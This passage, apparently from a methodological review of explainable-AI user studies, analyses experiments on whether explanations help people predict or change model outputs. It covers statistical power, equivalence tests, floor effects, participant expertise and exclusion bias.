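Participants first studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual sale prices. In the test, they guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, then saw its prediction. The researchers measured simulation error as the gap in dollars between the guess and the prediction. They preregistered the hypothesis that people would find the two-feature model with a visible formula easiest to predict.

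As hypothesized, people who saw the two-feature formula made smaller errors than the other three groups (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). The finding was replicated in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical US levels (t = −10.41, p < 0.001).

Those tests compare one group with the average of three others, two of which had the eight-feature model. The explanation effect is the difference between people who saw a formula and people who saw the same model as a black box. The published statistics make it possible to estimate this difference in standard deviations of participants' average errors:

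| Change in simulation error when the formula was visible | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature model | −0.63 | −0.76 |
| Eight-feature model | +0.18 | +0.31 |

With two features, seeing the formula helped a great deal. If errors follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw it did better than about three-quarters of those with the black box. With eight features, the formula seems to have made predictions slightly worse. The researchers had not registered a hypothesis about this, but they noted that errors were largest with the eight-feature formula in both experiments and suggested information overload as a possible reason.

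An experiment with groups of 250 can reliably detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, while one with groups of 30 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.72 or more. An experiment the size of Colin and colleagues' would probably have missed the harm from the eight-feature formula and might well have missed the benefit of the simpler one.

The gain with two features is real, but it does not show that people had learned how the model behaves. The formula stayed on the screen during the test, so they could calculate the answer. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet:

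2 × $350,000 + 1,240 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,680,000

The model's rounded prediction was $1.7 million. Anyone with a calculator could get this right on their first apartment and remember nothing about the model afterwards. The sum is longer with eight features, which may be one reason the eight-feature formula did not help.

Whether this counts as success depends on the purpose. A loan officer who always has the formula only needs to know how to use it. But someone who has to anticipate a model without its formula needs to have learned how the model behaves. To test that, experimenters need to hide the formula, as Colin and colleagues hid their heatmaps.

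Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some signs of learning in a pilot for a later experiment. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model or its prediction for that apartment. People who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did (t = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these people had learned the coefficients. This is only indirect evidence, because participants were asked to estimate the price, not the model's prediction.

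Being able to calculate the model's output also didn't help people recognise a bad one. The model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it put so much weight on bathrooms. In both experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than those with a black box.

### Placebos and matched controls in later studies

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was. All of them saw the input features, performance figures and SHAP scores for each feature. Some also read a language model's explanation of that case, and others read its explanation of a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with the matching one and 45.8% with the mismatched one. The differences were not significant.

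The right explanations made people significantly more confident than no explanation, but did not clearly make them more accurate. The wrong ones also seemed to raise confidence, though that result just missed significance (p = 0.051). The accuracy estimate for the right explanations is imprecise, with an interval from about 36% to 65%, so they could still have been quite useful. All groups had the SHAP scores, so the experiment tested only what the written text added.

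People can like placebo explanations as much as useful ones. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved chess puzzles with advice from an AI. Those given useful explanations scored higher than those given placebos, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. The study also did not show that placebos were more satisfying than no explanations. A placebo may still change behaviour. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier study in which placebos made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. In a simulation experiment, this could lower accuracy if people started to assume that the model was right and therefore predicted the true answer every time.

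The error-judging task and the chess puzzles did not require people to predict a model's output. Simulation studies since 2022 have also used other controls. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 131 students to four groups and asked them to predict whether a classifier would label eight pictures as ankle boots or sneakers. The control group saw only the pictures. Another group also saw "alterfactual" explanations, which change everything that does not affect the classifier's output, such as a shoe's colour. This group did better than the control group by 0.79 standard deviations (p = 0.002). A group that saw both alterfactual explanations and versions of the pictures altered to flip the output did better than the control group by 0.97 standard deviations.

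These gains may come partly from label leakage, because the explanations stayed visible while people made their predictions. Mertes and colleagues trained their image generator to make each alterfactual picture look like a real member of the class the classifier had chosen. If the classifier mistook a sneaker for a boot, participants might have seen a picture of a boot and answered "boot". The groups did not differ significantly in how well they identified the features that mattered to the classifier (p = 0.455), which fits this interpretation. An equal-information control could test it by showing participants an unrelated picture from the chosen class. If they did as well as the participants who saw alterfactual pictures, the gain would have come from seeing the answer.

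Researchers can also compare different kinds of explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an AI agent's behaviour, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted the action again. Their predictions improved after they read the new method's explanations, but they had also had more time to think. The comparison with participants who read text from a fixed template is more informative, because they also had a second attempt and something to read. The new explanations led to significantly better predictions than the template text did, and to about the same accuracy as explanations written by human experts.

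Schoenegger and colleagues likewise argue that their before-and-after design compares different methods fairly. Such a comparison can show which method is best, but the best method may still be no better than having no explanation.

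## Does a null result mean that explanations do not help?

A finding of no significant gain does not by itself show that explanations do not help. They may have no effect, or an effect too small for the study to detect. Participants may also have learned something that the test did not measure. In one experiment with fake hotel reviews, people who had seen a list of a model's key words became much better at changing its output, but no better at predicting it.

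Researchers often overlook the possibility that a study missed a real effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. It estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% mention that the study could have missed one.

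### How to show that a gain is too small to matter

An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than some chosen size, but not that it is exactly zero. Researchers choose the smallest gain that would matter, preferably before they collect data, and then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the results are incompatible with effects of that size or larger. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual version, a pair of one-sided tests. To show that an effect is smaller than 5 percentage points, one test has to reject gains of 5 points or more, and the other has to reject losses that large.

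Readers can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate at its own end. Combining this check with the ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes, shown here with invented numbers:

| Measured gain | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point limit |
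|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −3.4 to 4.4 | −2.8 to 3.8 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 2 points | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter |
| 8 points | 3.1 to 12.9 | 3.9 to 12.1 | There is a gain, and it may be large enough to matter |
| 2 points | −5.8 to 9.8 | −4.6 to 8.6 | Inconclusive |

People deciding whether to use an explanation often care only about the upper end of the interval. If the 90% interval ends below 5 points, they can reject a gain of 5 points or more, even if they can't rule out harm.

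Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* shows how much sample size matters. In its example, researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes does not change people's mood by half a point or more on a rating scale. With 15 people per group, the difference is −0.32 points and the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same difference, the interval runs from −0.50 to −0.14, just inside the half-point limit. The larger study shows both that mood changed and that the change was too small to matter.

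Ruling out a gain takes about as many people as detecting one. Suppose the true effect is zero, accuracy is 60%, each person makes 30 predictions and ρ is 0.05. For an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain, researchers need about 97 people per group, compared with 120 to detect a real gain of that size. They need about 134 per group to rule out a 5-point loss as well.

A study that plans its sample size can still end inconclusively. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to guess people's ages from photos with help from a model's guess. They recruited about 83 people per group to detect a difference of one year. The average error was 8.4 years with the model's guess alone and 8.0 years when a heatmap was added, which was not a significant improvement. But the published intervals imply a 90% interval for the improvement of about −0.3 to +1.1 years,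 so the heatmaps could have helped by the one year that the study was designed to detect.

Several null results together can also be uninformative. *Replication of null results* describes a cancer biology experiment and its replication, neither of which found a significant effect. Both had very small samples and large estimated effects, so even together they did not show whether there was an effect.

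### When the test is too hard or too easy

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that most people score near the minimum, whatever they have learned. On a test with two possible answers, the practical minimum is about 50%, because people can guess. Someone who knows the model's output on 10% of items and guesses on the rest will score 10% + 45% = 55% on average. If explanations raise that knowledge to 20%, the average score rises to 60%, so only half of the added knowledge shows up in the score.

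Partial knowledge of a model may not improve a participant's predictions at all. A participant may learn that the words "my family" push the model towards "fake" without learning how strongly other words push it the other way, and so still be unable to predict its answer reliably.

Floor effects can also make a measure unusable for some participants. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery* reports a learning task so difficult that the researchers could not calculate a learning rate for 32 of 100 people. The calculation is valid only for people who have stopped guessing at random.

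Ceiling effects occur when a test is too easy. Suppose explanations would raise everyone's score by 10 points, but half of the participants already score 95% without them. Those people can gain at most 5 points, so the average gain falls to 7.5. If scores vary as much as before, researchers need about 1.8 times as many participants to detect the gain.

It is hard to settle after the fact whether a floor or ceiling hid an effect. *Robustness of statistical methods* recounts a dispute about a failed replication in psychology. One researcher blamed a ceiling effect because many participants gave the highest possible rating, while others analysed the same data and disagreed.

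Researchers can avoid this kind of dispute by including a condition that should raise scores. In the visual question answering experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, feedback raised exact-answer accuracy by about 30 points, so the test could detect learning. In Colin and colleagues' fox task, no condition raised accuracy, so a floor effect remains possible.

### An experiment with editable hotel reviews

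Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, suspected that predicting a model's output after seeing only a few examples was too difficult a test, so they added a second task in which participants edited a text to change the output. They also let participants query the model with their own inputs.

The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and it was right 87.8% of the time. The other was BERT, a neural network for text, and it was right 89.8% of the time. People can identify fake reviews only about 60% of the time, so participants could not score well just by judging the reviews themselves.

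The 173 crowdworkers were split at random into seven groups of about 25. Each model had a control group without explanations. For the logistic regression, one group saw the model's own word weights as highlights. For BERT, there were four kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** highlights.
- **Integrated gradients**, another method that scores each word.
- **Weights from an imitation model.** The researchers trained a simple word-weight model to copy BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT on 88.2% of them.
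- **The same weights plus key words.** Participants also saw the 20 words that the imitation model linked most strongly with each class.

Each session lasted 90 minutes and covered 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each training review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then saw the output, the model's confidence and any explanation, and had three minutes to try to flip the output by editing the review. The display updated as they typed. They could reword the review or change incidental details, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but could not change what it said about the stay.

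One test review followed every two training reviews, so that participants had less time to forget what they had learned. During test reviews they no longer saw explanations, but they still saw how the model responded to their edits. On average, participants made 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

### Did the explanations improve predictions?

The table shows the results for both tasks. The gains come from a regression, so subtracting the averages gives slightly different values.

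| | Simulation accuracy | Gain in points (95% interval) | Outputs flipped in the test | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | | | | |
| No explanation | 53.1% | | 15.0% | |
| Word weights | 54.5% | +2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) | 16.0% | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |
| **BERT** | | | | |
| No explanation | 57.1% | | 12.4% | |
| LIME | 56.4% | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | 7.7% | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) |
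| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) | 13.6% | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| Imitation weights | 60.5% | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | 21.3% | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) |
| Imitation weights and key words | 55.7% | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) | 31.6% | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) |

No explanation significantly improved simulation accuracy, which stayed between 53% and 61%. People could have scored that well without learning anything about the models. Someone who judges 60% of reviews correctly would agree with a 90%-accurate model about 58% of the time, if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's.

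Some of the null results are more informative than others. LIME's 90% interval runs from about −4.6 to +4.5 points, so LIME passes an equivalence test with a 5-point limit but not one with a 3-point limit. The intervals for integrated gradients and for the key words also rule out a 5-point gain. A gain of that size is still possible for the two sets of weights without key words, whose 90% intervals extend to about 6 and 8 points.

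*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes another way to weigh a null result, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit one effect size than another. A ratio of 8 is a common benchmark for moderately strong evidence. LIME's result is more than 600 times as likely with a true gain of zero as with a gain of 10 points, but only about 5 times as likely as with a gain of 5 points, and less than twice as likely as with a gain of 3.

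Even the intervals that exclude a 5-point gain apply only to the average over the whole session. Arora and colleagues combined all 30 guesses because participants guessed on each review before seeing its explanation. But participants had seen no explanations before the first guess and only a few before the next several. If the benefit grew steadily from zero on the first review to 10 points on the last, the average gain would be 5 points. LIME could therefore have raised accuracy by up to about 9 points by the end of the session. Separate results for the ten test reviews would have been more informative.

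A floor effect is also possible, because no condition raised prediction accuracy. The experiment can't show whether the explanations taught people nothing useful for prediction or whether the predictions were so difficult that what people learned made no difference.

### Did the analysis account for differences between people?

The width of these intervals depends on how the researchers handled repeated answers from the same person. They used a mixed-effects model, which combines fixed effects, such as the effect of an explanation, with random effects. Researchers use random effects for things they regard as a sample from a larger population, such as participants or test items. The model was:

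result = baseline + effect of the explanation + effect of the cohort + remaining error

A cohort was a set of participants who saw the same test reviews. Each of the five cohorts included people from every group. The random effect for cohort adjusts for some sets of reviews being harder than others, but not for some people being better at the task.

Arora and colleagues cite Chu and colleagues as the precedent for this analysis, but the latter included a random effect for every participant and every image. Leaving out the participant effect does no harm if each row of data is one person's average, because differences between people are then part of the remaining error. If each row is a single answer, the intervals are too narrow, because one person's answers are not independent of each other.

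Arora and colleagues do not state which they used, but their published intervals suggest that they analysed averages. For the share of outputs flipped in training, the standard error is about 4.1 points, whereas it would be only about 2.7 if every answer were independent.

For simulation accuracy, the two figures (2.8 and 2.6 points) are too close to show whether the researchers analysed single answers or averages. We would expect similar figures even from an analysis of averages, because people who are mostly guessing differ little in accuracy. But if the researchers analysed single answers and ρ was 0.05, the correct standard error would be about 4 points. LIME's 90% interval would then extend to about 6.6 points and no longer rule out a 5-point gain.

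### Which explanations helped people change the output?

The key words clearly helped people in the editing task. People who had seen them flipped about three of the ten test reviews, compared with just over one in the control group. The gain of 18.7 points is more than four times its standard error, so it would easily remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The list itself seems to have mattered most, since people who saw only the imitation model's weights gained 7.3 points, which was not significant.

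Participants kept using key words from the list after it had disappeared. These words made up 17.1% of the words they inserted in training and 18.2% in the test, so people seem to have remembered at least some of them.

LIME and integrated gradients did not significantly help in the test, and the LIME group did slightly worse than the control group. When people in the LIME group first replaced a word, they chose one from the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time. But changing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than changing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation model. The problem was probably the information in LIME's explanations, not a lack of attention to them.

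Integrated gradients raised the share of flipped outputs by 8.8 points in training, while people could see the highlights, but by only 1.2 points in the test. The gain from the logistic regression's weights fell from 29.3 points to 2.6. People could follow these explanations on the screen without learning much that they could use later.

The evidence is weaker for another reported benefit. Arora and colleagues write that the logistic regression's weights helped people lower its confidence in the test by 3.0 points more than the control group did, a difference they call significant at the 0.05 level. But their regression table gives a gain of 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and marks it as significant only at the 0.1 level. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.07. The 3.0 figure is the simple difference between the group averages, and comparing those averages using their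 intervals would give a p-value of about 0.02. Whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level therefore depends on the analysis, so it is suggestive at best.

### Does editing measure the same understanding as prediction?

The group that saw the key words flipped the most outputs but predicted slightly less accurately than the control group, so editing seems to require different knowledge from prediction. Participants have to judge how all the words in a review combine when they predict BERT's output, but they may only need to know a few words that push the other way to flip it. Arora and colleagues chose the editing task because people might learn a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how all the words combine.

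Editing also let participants use trial and error, even in the test, by trying a word, watching the model's confidence and trying another. The control group could do this too, so the gain of 18.7 points still reflects what people learned from the explanations. But they may have learned which words to try first rather than how the model would respond.

Experiments on simpler systems also find a gap between the two abilities. In *Prediction, Explanation, and Control* (Tikhonov and DeDeo, 2023), people exchanged 45 messages with a chatbot that replied with one of four emoji according to hidden rules. Some participants then predicted its next reply, and others chose the message most likely to produce a given reply. With the harder set of rules, participants chose the right message 69% of the time but predicted the reply only 49% of the time, when chance was 50%. Tikhonov and DeDeo warn that the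 practice phase may have favoured the message-choosing task, because people chose their own messages during practice.

In a later experiment, people trained to steer the chatbot could also predict it, but people trained to predict it could not steer it. *Dynamics of decision-making* describes an earlier study by Osman and Speekenbrink with the same pattern. Practice at changing a system's output can therefore improve predictions, at least when the system is simple. It did not improve predictions of BERT, which responds to far more than the chatbot's four states and two possible messages.

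An editing task is the more relevant test for someone who wants to know what would get a rejected loan application approved, but doing well at it does not show that a person can anticipate a model's mistakes.

### Does querying the model make explanations unnecessary?

Arora and colleagues consider their null result on prediction stronger than earlier ones because participants had more access to the model and its explanations. But the control groups could query the model too, and people who can test their own ideas may have less need for explanations. Even so, there seems to have been room for explanations to help, since the control groups predicted the models correctly only 53% and 57% of the time.

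Everyone could query the model, so the experiment does not show whether querying itself helped. Some evidence suggests that interaction can help people learn from explanations. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) asked people to predict a model's income classifications before and after a learning phase. One group read a report containing all the explanations, while the other chose questions from a list and received the answers in a chat window. The question group did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The published statistics imply that a random member of that group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time.

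This result is less secure than its p-value makes it look. The p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.008. More importantly, Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of their 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with an attribute that had no influence on the model. How people saw the explanations could have affected who made this mistake, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

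Interaction does not help with every task. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), people decided whether to accept an image classifier's label. Some could choose which parts of the image the classifier should focus on and watch its output change, but this did not always make their decisions more accurate.

Neither of these experiments compared querying with and without explanations. Researchers could do so by giving four groups of people explanations, query access, both or neither. They could then test whether explanations help less when people can query the model, but detecting such a difference would take about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of explanations alone.

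## Do the results depend on who takes part?

The results probably depend on who takes part, but few researchers have tested this directly. In two experiments with images, people who knew a lot about neural networks predicted a network's behaviour about as well as people who did not. Researchers have hardly ever given domain experts, such as doctors or fraud analysts, the same simulation task as lay people. The choice of participants also affects how noisy the results are and how many people researchers have to exclude, and excluding people can bias a comparison.

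### Crowdworkers, students, practitioners and domain experts

The table gives rough figures based on published experiments.

| | Prior knowledge | Attention | Cost | Number available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Usually little about the model or its subject | Varies widely | A few dollars for a short session | Hundreds or thousands |
| Students | Depends on their course, often some statistics or programming | Usually good in supervised sessions | About $15 an hour | Dozens to a few hundred |
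| Machine-learning practitioners | How models work and fail, but not necessarily the subject | Usually good | About $20 an hour | Usually fewer than 50 |
| Domain experts | The true answers, or how to find them | Usually good, but their time is limited | Time away from skilled work | From a handful to a few dozen |

Hase and Bansal recruited undergraduates with quantitative training because the explanations in their study relied on ideas such as conditional probability. A gain among these students might not carry over to people unfamiliar with such ideas. Peters and Carman found that researchers often generalise their results far beyond the people they studied.

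Domain experts are the hardest participants to recruit. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe the logistical problems of an experiment with fraud analysts, who had to take time from their regular work. They suggest designing a simpler task with an expert's help and testing it on lay people first, but warn that the results may not carry over to the real job.

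### A few experts or many crowdworkers?

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) had hoped to use crowdworkers in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, but ran their full experiment with graduate students and postdocs in machine learning. They wanted to find models that people could simulate quickly. Participants saw a decision tree, a flowchart that leads to a classification, and worked out its output for a given case. An algorithm used their average response time to choose the next tree to test.

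In pilot studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, crowdworkers earned $2 for answering 16 questions about one tree. After exclusions, 33 people had used one tree and 24 had used another with longer paths. The tree with longer paths had a slightly lower mean time per question (30.9 seconds, standard error 2.3, compared with 31.6 seconds, standard error 3.0) but a higher median (30.3 seconds, compared with 26.9). The pilot studies therefore could not show which tree people found easier.

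The standard errors imply that people's average times had a standard deviation of about 17 seconds in one group and 11 in the other. Detecting a 5-second difference between two trees with 80% power would take about 133 people per tree. At that sample size, the full procedure, which tested 12 trees, would have cost about $3,200 in payments. Even with samples as small as the pilot's, Lage and colleagues expected to spend about $1,000 on each run.

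On Mechanical Turk, they also had to use different people for each tree. The algorithm needed the results for one tree to choose the next, and it would have been difficult to keep bringing the same crowdworkers back. The students and postdocs could return, so each of them answered questions about all the trees. Seven people took part in the experiment on census records and nine in the one on mushrooms.

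The variance was much lower with machine-learning researchers than with crowdworkers, but there were still no statistically significant differences, which the paper attributes to the small number of participants. The lower variance doesn't show that machine-learning researchers are more consistent, because the design also changed from between-participant to within-participant, and that alone would have removed much of the variation between people.

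Because participants were tested repeatedly, practice could again have affected the results. To check, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became about 2 seconds faster. They considered this small compared with the improvements in their experiment, but one person's results are weak evidence of how much others would improve.

A uniform group needs fewer participants because the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation. If experts vary half as much as crowdworkers, seven experts give as precise an average as 28 crowdworkers. Either sample would still be too small to detect most plausible gains in simulation accuracy.

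### Do experts in neural networks predict better?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, believed they were the first to compare experts with lay people in a test of explanations. Participants studied images that strongly activated a feature map, a part of an image-recognition network that responds to particular patterns, such as stripes or dogs' faces. They then chose which of two new photos would also strongly activate it.

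In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time after studying photos and 82% of the time after studying synthetic images, which a computer had generated to activate the feature map as strongly as possible. A second experiment with 23 participants compared experts, who knew about this kind of network, with lay people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.44), and both did better with photos.

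This is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference. The published error bars suggest that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 10 points. If about half the participants were experts, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 10 points. The difference would have had to be even larger to show that one kind of image helped experts more than lay people.

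*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task that resembled counterfactual simulation. The 50 crowdworkers in each condition saw two copies of a photo with different parts covered and chose the copy they thought would activate part of the network more strongly. They were right about 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 67% of the time with them, whichever kind they saw.

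Two of the researchers also did the task and were only 1 to 6 points more accurate than the crowdworkers. They had designed the experiment and had good reason to concentrate, so the crowdworkers' modest scores are probably due more to the difficulty of the task than to a lack of effort.

Knowledge of a particular type of model may matter more than general expertise. In the informal trial by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the specialist in visual question answering did much better than the other computer vision researcher, but there was only one person of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance or individual ability.

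### Do heatmaps help machine-learning practitioners?

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience. In one of the two tasks, counterfactual simulation, participants saw a photo, a model's judgement of whether it showed a bus or a train, and a copy of the photo with a large blurred patch. They predicted whether the blur would change the model's output.

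Everyone first studied 32 examples. One group saw no explanations, and six groups saw one of three kinds of heatmap, either only with the examples or in the test as well. Two kinds came from standard methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The researchers drew the third kind, called an oracle, using simple rules that revealed as much as possible about the right answers.

People without explanations were right 56.9% of the time. The heatmap groups scored between 54.2% and 68.1%, and none of the differences was significant. The highest score came from people who could see the oracle heatmaps during the test.

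Each group had only about six people, who answered 12 questions each. The published confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be if every answer came from a different person, so they are probably too narrow. With ρ at 0.05, the minimum detectable effect is roughly 25 to 30 points. The 11-point gain with the oracle heatmaps has an approximate 95% interval from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 31. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that people varied widely.

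The participants' written descriptions of the model suggest that heatmaps can distract even people with relevant experience. One pattern in the model's behaviour was that blurring a photo did not change its answer if it had found no bus or train in the original. Five of the six people without explanations (83.3%) mentioned this, compared with three of the 24 who saw standard heatmaps (12.5%). Such a large difference is unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.002 in an exact test), although it is one of several comparisons that the researchers could have made.

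### When does domain knowledge help?

A domain expert often knows the true answer, but the model may give a different one. To predict its output, the expert also needs to judge whether the model will be right. For a model with two possible outputs:

simulation accuracy = qk + (1 − q)(1 − k)

Here k is the probability that the participant knows the true answer, and q is the probability that they correctly judge whether the model will be right. The formula assumes that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The participant predicts correctly if both judgements are right. They also predict correctly if both are wrong, because the mistakes cancel out when there are only two possible outputs.

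Suppose an expert knows the true answer 95% of the time and a layperson 60% of the time:

| How often the participant correctly judges whether the model will be right | Expert's simulation accuracy | Layperson's simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% | 56% |
| 85% | 82% | 57% |

Domain knowledge helps participants predict a model's output if they understand when the model fails, but makes their predictions worse if they are mistaken about this. For example, a doctor may expect a model to struggle with the X-rays that doctors find difficult. If the model instead fails on easy ones, the doctor will often predict its output incorrectly, while a layperson's guesses will stay closer to chance.

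The last row also applies to someone who assumes that a model with 85% accuracy is always right. On an ordinary mix of test items, an expert who assumes this beats a similar layperson by about 25 points. Balancing by correctness removes this advantage, so balancing is even more important when comparing experts with lay people than in other simulation experiments.

Experts and lay people also differ in age, education and much else. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) describes a way to separate the effect of knowledge from these differences. The researchers compared doctors with computer science students on three tasks. The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. The students became the experts on telling male from female monarch butterflies, because the researchers taught only them how. Both groups learned to tell monarchs from a similar species, which served as a check because neither group should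 have had an advantage.

That experiment measured trust in a model, not simulation accuracy, but the same method would suit a simulation experiment. Researchers could also choose at random which participants to teach, to test whether knowledge itself changes the explanation effect.

### The experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments with the fraud-prevention company Feedzai tested explanations on professional analysts doing something close to their real work. The experiments measured the analysts' decisions about whether online purchases were fraudulent, not how well they could simulate the model. In most conditions, the analysts could already see the model's risk score, so they had no need to predict it.

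Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had access to three analysts. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then also the risk score, and finally an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and more transactions. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

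| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in the 2021 experiment | Accuracy in the 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and risk score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Details, score and real explanation | 56.5% to 59.7% | 80.9% to 83.2% |
| Details, score and placebo | Not tested | 81.2% to 82.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, the risk score seemed to make decisions worse, and explanations seemed to partly reverse this. The first effect had a p-value of 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues counted as significant because they used a threshold of 0.1. The second was not significant even at that threshold.

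In the 2022 experiment, analysts were more accurate with the score than without it (p = 0.03), and real explanations did no better than placebos. Analysts took 51 seconds per transaction with the score alone and 58 to 67 seconds with real explanations. They also felt more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter, although their decisions did not improve.

The two columns are not directly comparable because half the transactions in the 2021 experiment were fraudulent, compared with a realistic 15% in 2022. Approving every purchase in 2022 would have been right 85% of the time, so Amarasinghe and colleagues focused on lost revenue. They found no significant benefit from explanations on that measure either.

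With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions. They randomised the transactions instead and ran the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons. The 500 transactions per condition in 2022 were enough to detect a change of about 7 points in these three people's accuracy, assuming each decision was independent. More transactions would not show how other analysts respond.

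Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise forward simulation because few people have to predict a model's output in their work. They also cite evidence that success at forward simulation does not predict whether explanations help with real decisions. Conversely, their own results don't show whether the explanations would have helped the analysts predict the risk score if it had been hidden.

### How exclusions can create a false gain

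Crowdworkers are easy to recruit, but researchers often discard a large share of their answers. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image-recognition models using a task like the one with feature maps. The researchers collected 133,310 answers on Mechanical Turk, of which 76,000 (57%) passed their quality checks.

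They had already limited recruitment to people with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. They then rejected sessions in which a person:

- needed too many attempts at the practice questions
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- missed more than one of five very easy questions, known as catch trials
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500 seconds
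- chose the image in the same position more than 90% of the time

Some people also took part more than once because of a technical problem, and 10,570 answers failed for that reason alone. Without those, about 38% of the answers still failed. The researchers had planned the experiment using a pilot on themselves and other lab members. Everyone in the pilot understood the task, so the researchers could not tell from it how many crowdworkers would fail the checks.

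Discarding careless answers reduces noise, but it can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose explanations are useless, and each group has 70 careful people who score 70% and 30 careless people who score 50%. Both groups average 64%. The explanation group then takes a quiz about the explanations, which removes all 30 careless people. A simpler check removes only 10 of the control group's careless people. The averages are now 70% and 65.6%, so the explanations appear to add more than 4 percentage points.

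This can happen even if both groups face the same rules. Long or confusing explanations may cause less patient people to give up or run out of time, so the people who remain for the test are more persistent. Recruiting replacements until both groups are the same size doesn't solve the problem, because the replacements can drop out unevenly for the same reasons.

The 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues may have had a mild form of this problem. Crowdworkers with reference images had to repeat the practice questions until they got them all right, and the researchers excluded people who needed too many attempts. The control group didn't have to meet this standard, because the practice questions had no obvious answers without reference images. Part of the 6 or 7 point gain could therefore come from stricter screening.

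Screening probably does not explain the whole gain. The two researchers who did the task were not screened, and they beat the crowd by 1 to 6 points in every condition, so they must have gained at least a point or so from the reference images. Their gain may also be an underestimate, because they judged the same photos in all five conditions and could have remembered what they had learned from the reference images.

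The safest approach is to screen people before assigning them to groups. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, crowdworkers first tried two examples without explanations, and the researchers turned away anyone who guessed within five seconds, which was too fast to have read the review. If researchers assign groups only after a test like this, the test can't favour the explanation group, but the results apply only to people who pass.

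When researchers must exclude people after assigning them to groups, they can set the exclusion rules in advance, report how many people each group lost, and repeat the analysis with everyone included. Zimmermann and colleagues published the rejected answers from their 2023 experiment along with the accepted ones, so other researchers can check whether the exclusions affected the results.

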